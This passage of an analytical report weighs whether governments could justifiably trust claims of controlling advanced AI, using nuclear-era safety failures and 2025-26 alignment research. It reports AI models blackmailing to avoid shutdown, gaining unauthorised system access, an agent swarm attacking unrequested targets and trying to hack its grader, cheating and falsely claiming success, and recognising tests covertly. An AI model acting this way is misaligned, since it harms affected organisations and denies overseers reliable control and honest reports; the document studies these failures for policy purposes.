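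Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the full argument in a 1946 report. The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than radiation cools it. Where they were unsure, they deliberately overestimated the danger, assuming, for example, that fast-moving nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch and that each fusion releases as much usable energy as possible. Even so, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest, a factor of 1.6, at around a hundred billion degrees, which no bomb then planned could produce in a large enough volume of air.

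Before Trinity, the first nuclear test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that Konopinski's calculation had already shown that it could not. The calculation worked as a check on the project because people made it early and took it seriously.

The figure usually quoted with the story is much less reliable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation in which Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that calculations had put it slightly lower. In her account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton also said it would be "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. This suggests that at least one senior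 figure in a wartime race thought some dangers were worse than losing.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the probability of atmospheric ignition that Buck attributed to Compton. The 1946 report shows that energy losses exceed gains but gives no probability. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. Bethe had written in the 1970s that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". But Compton never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure and did regard a risk of that size as roughly the limit of what was acceptable.

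Even as a limit, three in a million is questionable. In 1945, when the world's population was about 2.3 billion, it corresponded to about 7,000 expected deaths. A British standard for nuclear waste tolerates at most a one-in-a-million annual risk of an accident that might kill about five people. Kent scales this standard to everyone on earth and gets a limit of about one in a thousand trillion a year. Yet a leader who launched a sprint at 99 percent confidence in control, as in the earlier payoff example, would accept a risk more than 3,000 times Compton's limit.

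The only probability the physicists could honestly have estimated in 1945, if any, was the chance that their argument contained a mistake, and they seem not to have tried. Nine years later, designers from the same laboratory overlooked a reaction in the Castle Bravo bomb.

### Why careful people were wrong

A calculation does not show what has been left out of it. The ignition report erred towards overstating the danger throughout, but Wiescher and Langanke note that it did not consider a reaction in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. The omission made no difference to whether the air would ignite, but by the 1960s weapons tests had roughly doubled the concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. Both this reaction and the one in lithium-7 involved neutrons, and in both cases very good physicists had been concentrating on something else.

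The ignition analysis was probably protected by the limits it stated for its conclusion. The conclusion applied to the bombs then under consideration, and the report called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support. When bombs grew much larger, the government built an accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to measure the nitrogen reaction, and the measurements showed that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. The planners of Bravo had no such measurements of stratospheric fallout. They had only one earlier test with little detected fallout, and they had never found most of its debris.

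A single successful test is weak evidence that a procedure is reliable, because a procedure that fails 19 times out of 20 will pass one trial 5 percent of the time. To be 95 percent sure that a procedure fails less than once in a hundred times, engineers would need about 300 successes in a row under similar conditions. Meeting Compton's standard would take about a million. Weapons programmes have no such record for a new kind of device, so they have to rely on theory, which may have gaps.

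Physicists have also been too easily reassured by evidence that similar natural events did no harm. In 1999 some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, might create a form of matter that would consume the earth. A group of physicists argued that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. One version of their argument showed only that the risk was below about 1 in 10,000, which they described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent objected that nobody would accept such a risk to the whole planet. Kent did not dispute their theoretical reasons for thinking there was no danger, but he complains that officials had approved the experiment partly because of the original argument and never publicised the change.

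Secrecy keeps out people who might notice such mistakes. The scientists who measured the nitrogen reaction at Oak Ridge were not told why anyone wanted the data, so they could not ask whether they were measuring the right thing. But secrecy need not suppress all criticism. The Bravo planners argued freely among themselves, and their scientific director, Alvin Graves, asked the Weather Bureau to review Pate's typhoon theory even though he thought it was wrong. The Soviet system was much more closed and excluded even the doctors treating the victims.

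An organisation can also fail to act on bad news without anyone lying. In Alibek's account, the only warning about the filter was a handwritten note. Plank's warning reached the people in charge, but they already had an explanation for why it did not matter. During the Star Wars programme, Woodruff drafted corrections to optimistic claims about the X-ray laser but did not send them.

### Are such accidents normal?

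Sociologists and political scientists have argued for decades about how far good management can prevent accidents like these. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow claimed that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These are systems complex enough for small faults to combine in unforeseen ways, and so tightly linked that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complicated.

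A group of Berkeley researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work with very few disasters. They attributed this to leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training, and a willingness to let junior staff stop an operation.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No American weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, which seems to favour the optimists, but Sagan found many close calls. In 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near a radar station at Thule in Greenland. The bomber was there as a safety measure, so that its crew could confirm whether a sudden loss of contact with the station meant a Soviet attack.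 If one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, it could have been mistaken for such an attack. Sagan also found that military organisations tended to explain away their near misses instead of learning from them.

La Porte objected that his group had never promised freedom from accidents, and had only described how some organisations do much better than expected. A close call that ends safely may also show that the safeguards worked. But the organisations his group studied, such as aircraft carriers, repeat the same operations constantly and learn quickly from their mistakes. Bravo was only the second American surface explosion in the megaton range. An intelligence recursion would be the first of its kind, so a government that started one could not count on the conditions that make those organisations reliable.

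Perrow's theory does not fit the two accidents especially well. Bravo went wrong because of errors in two models, and the Sverdlovsk release, if Alibek is right, because of one missing part that a better routine would have replaced. Sagan's account of what organisations do with unwelcome information fits better. That is a little encouraging, because changing how an organisation treats warnings is easier than simplifying a system, although neither would have revealed the lithium-7 reaction.

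### What the accidents cannot show

People remember Bravo and Sverdlovsk because they went wrong, so the two cases are little evidence of how often such programmes fail. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, including 67 in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. By Kunkle and Ristvet's count, only Bravo caused prompt harm to civilians, though this excludes slower harm such as cancers caused by fallout. Designers also sometimes overestimated yields. Koon, another bomb in the Castle series, produced about a tenth of its expected yield. Errors in both directions suggest poor calibration, much like that of the NATO officials who were too sure of their judgements, rather than a consistent bias towards underestimating danger.

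Overconfidence probably wasn't why either government went ahead, either. If the Americans had known that Bravo would reach 15 megatons, they would probably have evacuated the atolls and tested it anyway, because they wanted the weapon. Underestimating the yield mainly affected how many precautions they took. Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons badly enough to break a treaty, and kept making them after the Sverdlovsk accident. These cases are therefore better evidence that overconfidence makes governments careless than that it leads them to start weapons programmes.

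The ignition question was different because the feared accident would have killed everyone, including the people running the project. Compton, at least, said he would have stopped, though he said it fourteen years after the war, about a choice he never had to make. If he would have, a government's estimate of the danger can determine whether it proceeds when the possible loss is total, so a mistaken estimate matters far more in such cases.

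### More cautious or more discreet

The American response to Bravo was partly cautious. Documents in the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* show that the government greatly enlarged the zone that ships had to avoid, and delayed the islanders' return to Rongelap because it was still unsafe. Scientists surveyed the sea after a later Castle test, and in 1956 aircraft flew through new mushroom clouds. The crews found that radiation was five to ten times as strong in the head as in the stem, which settled how radiation was distributed in the cloud, a question the planners had got wrong. The programme did not slow much. The next test, an 11-megaton explosion, took place at Bikini on 27 March 1954, less than four weeks after Bravo.

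Officials were less open about the cause. On 31 March Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that the wind had not followed the forecast, which made the accident sound like bad luck. Within about a week of the explosion, an internal analysis had already traced much of the fallout to the head of the cloud. Some winds had differed from the forecast, but Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that these differences did not cause the contamination of the inhabited islands.

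The Lucky Dragon's return to Japan with a sick crew damaged American relations with Tokyo. In May the Marshall Islanders petitioned for an end to testing in the area. The outcry over fallout fed a campaign that led to a pause in testing in 1958 and a 1963 treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water. The signatories went on testing underground, which was much safer for the public and much harder for others to observe.

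The Soviet government faced nothing like this after Sverdlovsk, because the victims were its own citizens and it controlled their medical records. It may have improved its filters, but the surviving evidence mostly shows that it concealed the accident and built a new factory. The two cases seem to differ more because of who could see the damage than because of the character of the governments. If an AI project briefly lost control of a system inside its own data centre and then recovered it, outsiders would probably see very little, so the incident would be closer to Sverdlovsk than to Bravo.

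Concealment can leave a state ignorant of its own mistakes. Yeltsin was the Communist Party's chief official in the Sverdlovsk region during the 1979 anthrax outbreak, yet as president of Russia in late 1991 he still had to order an inquiry into where the anthrax had come from.

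## How far alignment results can justify confidence in control

Unlike the Soviet military after the Sverdlovsk accident, AI companies publish a good deal about how their systems misbehave, so a government that heard alignment was solved would have evidence to examine. In late 2026, that evidence would include test scores that improved sharply during 2025, experiments in which good behaviour carried over to new situations, and admissions from researchers at the same companies that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. The government would have to judge how well results on current systems would apply to a far more capable one.

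### The case for optimism

Early in 2025, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, was nervous enough to write an internal memo. Companies were relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results, and several of the new models cheated on coding tests or lied. In fictional scenarios, most of them were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. By January 2026, when Leike published *Alignment is not solved*, he thought the memo had aged badly. He still considered aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem, but wrote that it increasingly looked solvable.

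Leike's main evidence is automated auditing. One AI model places the model under test in a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Another model then grades the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, behaved much better than the Claude models released that May, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, behaved better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Leike calls the method very imperfect but thinks it is the best measure anyone has.

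Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, credits competition for some of this progress, because companies rushing to release models need good tools for finding faults in them. Formal models of AI races mostly predict the opposite. Both could be right, since competition gives companies a reason to remove faults that customers and auditors notice, but much less reason to look for faults that would appear only in a far more capable system. Rinehart warns that the trend may not hold when capability grows by another order of magnitude.

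The best evidence that researchers can improve a model's behaviour beyond the cases they train it on comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in three kinds of fictional dilemma, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They compared several sets of training examples.

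| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| An AI declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same, with the reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advising a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

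In the advice examples, the person has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, whereas in the test the AI has to act. The training still carried over, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on fictional stories about admirable AIs and on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Together, the stories and documents cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on the documents survived later reinforcement learning, the stage Leike had worried about.

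AI systems can now do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of Claude agents to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and making things up. For all ten, the agents' best-scoring method also helped on a test they had never seen, and the methods chosen for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also beat proposals by 28 experienced researchers, though the comparison favours the agents, which could try about 150 methods while the researchers had to submit one idea without testing it.

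### When a good score means little

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit of their models. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing most of it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how a good score on one alignment test could mislead a government. Leike notes that blackmail and similar behaviour fell to essentially zero with this model and stayed there. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on dilemmas like those in the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had better training. An official who saw only the blackmail scores would think the problem was solved in both models.

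Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic at the end of 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice experiment shows that good generalisation is possible, but Lindsey's account suggests that it is not yet the rule, and that researchers cannot reliably predict which training will generalise.

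Events outside the laboratory support the same conclusion. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and to two alignment faults: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier reports on its models but had not managed to remove them. Because the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, the incidents are better evidence about the models' dispositions than about the products customers use.

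### Models that recognise a test

An audit is good evidence only if a model behaves in the audit as it would elsewhere. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. For a random pair with one transcript of each kind, the weakest models rated the test transcript as more test-like about 76 percent of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did so about 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest.

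The experiment measures whether models can recognize a test when asked. It does not show that they consider the question unprompted, or that they behave differently when they do. The evidence on both points is mixed. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in about 20 percent of cases early in training and 80 percent later. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In an audit of Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model represented the situation as a test internally but did not mention this in its output.

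Some evidence is reassuring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Leike's argument is more direct. Anthropic removed a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 much more alert to tests, and the final model was less alert and better behaved. He concludes that test recognition explains only a small part of the progress in 2025, though he says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

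Leike is probably right about the average audit, but a government would care most about the scenarios with the highest stakes. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) told an early version of Opus 4.5 that it was doing internal research at Anthropic. The model rarely disputed this openly, but it was less sure of its setting when the task was related to safety. A model that recognises an evaluation may behave better than usual, or worse if it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

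### What one passed test is worth

A passed test should raise a government's confidence, but often by less than officials would expect. Suppose, for illustration, that experts think a new system has a 20 percent chance of being controllable. A controllable system passes the test 95 percent of the time, while an uncontrollable one passes 40 percent of the time because the test misses some faults. A pass would then raise the chance that the system is controllable to only about 37 percent.

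Out of 100 such systems, 20 are controllable and 19 of those pass. The other 80 are not, and 32 of those pass as well. That makes 51 passes, of which 19 are deserved:

confidence after a pass = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.19 / 0.51 ≈ 37%

Passing the test raises confidence that the system is controllable from 20 percent to nearly 40 percent, so the system is still more likely than not to be uncontrollable. A failure would be much more informative, cutting that confidence to about 2 percent. People often mistake the 95 percent chance that a controllable system passes for the chance that a system that has passed is controllable.

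The result depends mainly on how often uncontrollable systems pass.

| Chance that an uncontrollable system passes | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|
| 90% | 21% |
| 40% | 37% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 1% | 96% |

Training on the test teaches uncontrollable systems to pass, which moves a project towards the top of this table. If 90 percent of uncontrollable systems pass, a pass is almost no evidence of control. In the earlier payoff example, a state facing a 50 percent chance of sabotage needed about 95 percent confidence in control before it would sprint. For a single test to raise its confidence from 20 percent to that level, no more than about 1.25 percent of uncontrollable systems could pass. To show that with reasonable certainty, testers would need to catch about 240 uncontrollable systems in a row.

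Researchers have no sample of uncontrollable superintelligences to test audits on, so they deliberately build misaligned models and see whether auditors can work out what is wrong with them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that auditing agents did better at this when they could use the new translation tool. These exercises measure how often auditors miss a fault, but only in weak systems whose faults researchers planted.

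More tests help if they are independent. With the same assumptions, two passes would raise confidence to 59 percent, and seven would raise it to just above 99 percent. But tests of the same model often miss the same problems. If an uncontrollable system that passed the first test had a 90 percent chance of passing the second, the second pass would raise confidence only from 37 to about 39 percent. Many good results can therefore provide little more evidence than the first one.

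Confidence after a test also depends on confidence before it. The same pass can raise one person's confidence from 50 percent to 70 percent and another's from 80 percent to 90 percent. Two officials can therefore both read a result correctly and still disagree about whether it is safe to go ahead.

### Systems that nobody can rehearse

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. Leike gives a reason for this worry that many researchers share. People can still read the output of today's models and see whether it makes sense, which he calls doing alignment "on easy mode". Once a model's work is beyond human understanding, developers will be improving scores on a test they cannot inspect and do not fully trust.

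This problem is worse for an intelligence recursion than for ordinary product development, because nobody can safely rehearse the later stages. To find out whether a superintelligence would obey when it had the power to refuse, a developer would have to give it that power. Containment strong enough to make the experiment safe would also keep it from testing the situation people fear. Testing a weaker system is safe, but confidence in control then depends on whether the results carry over to the stronger one. Chen and colleagues found that their methods carried over to models 4.7 times larger, which is useful, but a recursion that compressed a decade of progress into a year would require a much larger extrapolation.

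Rinehart's optimism rests on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's argument that societies find safety by trial and error, so stopping the search deprives them of knowledge they need. That is a good argument wherever errors are survivable. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment lacks this kind of safe feedback.

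Leike argues that people only have to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust, then let it work on aligning the next system. He expects this to be much easier than aligning a superintelligence themselves, because human experts can read and check the work of a human-level researcher. He also sees the transition as gradual, since Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code and reads most of the transcripts.

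Bowkis and colleagues doubt that checking will be so easy, even if the AI researchers have no hidden aims. Their argument starts from tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Two of these are central to any claim of control:

- Researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they measure substitutes such as honesty tests, and then have to judge how much the substitutes reveal.
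- They also have to combine many results that share assumptions, data and methods. A mistake here can produce a badly overconfident conclusion even if every single result is correct.

Human researchers can share a mistake for decades, as physicists did when they accepted that light travelled through an aether. Relying on AIs to do research adds other problems. Training rewards them for work that looks right to human reviewers, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots, whereas rival human laboratories sometimes catch each other's errors. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat 45 percent of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples. An AI asked to show that its successor is controllable might also be facing an impossible task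 without anyone knowing it.

Leike concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks of this kind. He thinks researchers can work around the problem by having AI systems try many ideas, filter the results, and replicate the important ones several times. Replication would catch accidents and noise, but it would do less about an error that every copy makes. The disagreement is therefore about how often such shared errors occur, which nobody has measured for research on systems more capable than people. Chen and colleagues do not settle the question, because they deliberately chose faults that existing tests can measure.

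Errors also compound when each generation of AI hands the work to the next. If each generation has a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing its successor, given that all earlier clearances were correct, the chance that ten clearances in a row are correct is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. With a 1 percent error rate, the chance is about 90 percent, which would still be too low for the state in the payoff example. Later generations might catch earlier mistakes, but a misaligned system could not be relied on to do so.

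### Five projects, one mistake

So far the question has been whether one project is right about its own system. For deterrence, what matters is whether any project is wrong. Suppose five projects, in whatever countries, each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that they have control. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is:

1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ = 1 − 0.59 = 41%

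With ten projects, the chance is 65 percent. To keep it below 5 percent with five projects, each would need an error rate of about 1 percent or less. The test in the earlier example would be far too unreliable. If all five systems were uncontrollable and each had a 40 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 92 percent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general form of this problem. When any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the member with the highest estimate of its value in effect decides for the group. The group will then act too often, even if its members are unbiased, sensible and concerned only for the common good. In the paper's example, nineteen of twenty advanced countries decide against cooling the planet by spraying aerosols, and the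 twentieth does it anyway.

For the same reason, a government should be suspicious of its own confidence. If four comparable projects have seen similar evidence and concluded that they do not have control, the fifth is more likely to have made an error than to have seen something the others missed. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that members of such a group share their data and reasoning, or require more evidence before acting than they would alone. In one version of their model, an agent with three peers should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds zero by at least one standard deviation of the estimation error.

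Two of their assumptions fit AI projects badly. They assume that everyone wants what is best for the group, but a state that sprints expects to gain at its rivals' expense, so it will probably act on weaker evidence. They also assume that errors are independent. Projects that copy one another's methods are more likely to be wrong together, which lowers the chance that at least one is wrong. In the extreme case, where all five are always right or wrong together, that chance falls to 10 percent, but a mistake leaves no project able to warn the others.

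The curse also applies to sabotage, since Bostrom and colleagues include cases in which any member of a group can spoil something. If five rivals each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a harmless project was about to become dangerous, the chance that at least one would see reason to attack it is again 41 percent. Adding watchful rivals therefore makes a mistaken attack more likely, even as it makes a sprint less likely.

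*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle of conformity. People who acted against the consensus have often done good. This is a fair objection to conformity in general, but history is a poor guide to errors that would leave no historians to record them, such as one project irreversibly losing control of a superintelligence.

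### What a justified claim of control would contain

Transformer, an AI news publication, felt the need to answer talk that alignment was solved with Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. It quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent if there were political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Even this hopeful figure assumes the cooperation that a sprint would abandon. A government that wanted to rely on a claim of control in a sprint would need a much more specific case than falling scores:

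- **Scope.** The claim should name the system, how capable it is, what access it has, and what would count as losing control. It should also state where it stops applying, as the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere did for larger bombs.
- **A measured miss rate.** Auditors should have examined many systems with known faults, without being told which were faulty, and should report how many they passed by mistake.
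- **Tests that nobody trained on.** The developer should disclose what it trained on, and show from the model's internal activity, as well as its words, whether it took the tests to be real.
- **Predictions made in advance.** Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, which limits their ability to predict what the methods will do in new settings. A developer that had correctly forecast the behaviour of several successive generations, before testing them, would have a much better reason to trust its forecast for the next.
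- **The part played by AI.** The claim should explain which of the research AI systems did, how people checked it, and which conclusions would survive if that work turned out to be wrong.
- **A number for the whole argument.** It should combine the evidence without counting shared assumptions twice, and include the chance that the argument has a gap nobody has noticed, as the Bravo designers' calculation did.

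People with no stake in the answer would have to examine all this, as the evaluation group METR did with one of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026. The government would have to lower the resulting confidence estimate further if other projects with similar evidence had reached the opposite conclusion.

The claim would also no longer apply once a recursion produced the next system, and developers would need to say beforehand which result would make them stop. Lindsey's team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to building tools that can help within 6 to 18 months, partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This shift is a sensible response to present dangers, but it delays the kind of understanding that a claim about superintelligence would need.

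No developer has published a case of this kind for a superhuman system. Kutasov and colleagues report some of the most encouraging results, but they write that Anthropic's auditing cannot yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

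## What AI companies and governments do as their confidence changes

No company has shown that it could control a superintelligence, but several decide every few months whether a new model is safe enough to train further or release. They follow written rules that treat evidence of safety as a reason to go ahead. Governments have no comparable rules, so the evidence of how they respond to changes in confidence comes from officials' statements and from what they sign or decline to sign.

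### Safety as permission to proceed

Anthropic published the first of these rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework work in much the same way. Each company names a dangerous capability in advance, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model has the capability, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before releasing the model. For the most dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards during development.

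A company can therefore earn permission by showing either that the model falls short of the threshold or that the safeguards are good enough for a model that has reached it. The frameworks make it policy to allow more capable models when safeguards are better, much as drivers with better brakes go faster out of habit. This is reasonable, since a company would have little reason to collect good evidence if it never acted on it. The weakness is that the company usually judges its own evidence.

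Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 shows how safeguards can allow a company to release a model despite uncertainty about its risks. Anthropic's staff had been able to rule out that earlier models would help novices with weapons, but they could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4. The company released it because it had already prepared the next level of protection. According to its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, this included automatic screening of conversations about biological and similar weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model.

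Doubts about safety led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to postpone the release of a model on 11 July 2025. Anyone would be able to download the model, and he said the company needed more time for safety tests because it could not take the model back once it was out. OpenAI's researchers then trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold, and OpenAI published it on 5 August.

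Both cases concern misuse by people. The case closest to a fear of losing control came in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal models had hacked other organisations' websites. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, reports that both companies paused training on their new models and largely restarted it after strengthening internal safeguards. Anthropic traced its incidents partly to alignment faults that it had known about and failed to fix. The restart therefore seems to have depended more on better containment than on improvements in the models' behaviour.

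Doubt stopped the work and renewed confidence restarted it, as people worried about perceived breakthroughs would predict. But the companies went back to what they had been doing before, and nothing in the episode shows that extra confidence made them go faster than they otherwise would have. Private doubt also did not have the same effect as a public incident. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

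Competition can also lead companies to change their safety commitments. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's original policy promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. TIME magazine reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise, and that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, did not think stopping while competitors continued would help anyone. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development if it considered itself the leader of the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It would have no duty to delay if it thought the risk was just as high but believed a competitor was ahead.

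### The turn towards restraint in 2026

The people building the most advanced AI systems became more worried during 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

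The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing down later, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and that nobody would stop unilaterally. Several signatories had the authority to slow their own company's work, so the letter is good evidence that fear by itself does not produce restraint when competitors keep going.

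In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

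He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about misalignment. By 2026 they were a "gold mine", and he believed that even an extra year or two of research before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
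- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei sets a limit on the second step, which *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises. He thinks democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If that lead were six months, American companies could slow down by six months, and the rest of the year or two he hopes for would require China to slow down as well. In his scheme, the more people fear losing control, the more restraint is desirable, but competition limits how much is possible.

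Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI might escape human control but assuming, when he turns to China, that it will keep obeying the state. The criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei also says that Chinese projects will run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". His wording suggests that he trusts American control methods more than Chinese ones. A leader who trusts their own side's methods more will think that winning is safer than letting the rival win, even if both sides use much the same methods. A perceived breakthrough at home would increase this difference in trust.

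In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He believes AI can be built safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

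That last remark makes confidence the explicit condition for continuing. The condition is easy to satisfy and will seldom stop anyone, because it requires only a belief that safe AI is possible, not that anyone has achieved it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

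*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

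Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that this would not make a model safe. This matters for deterrence because a model that never reaches the public can still do AI research, which is all an intelligence recursion needs. Withholding releases would reduce misuse and cost the company revenue, but it would not slow the recursion, which is the part of the race rivals have most reason to fear.

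### Objections to the calls for pacing

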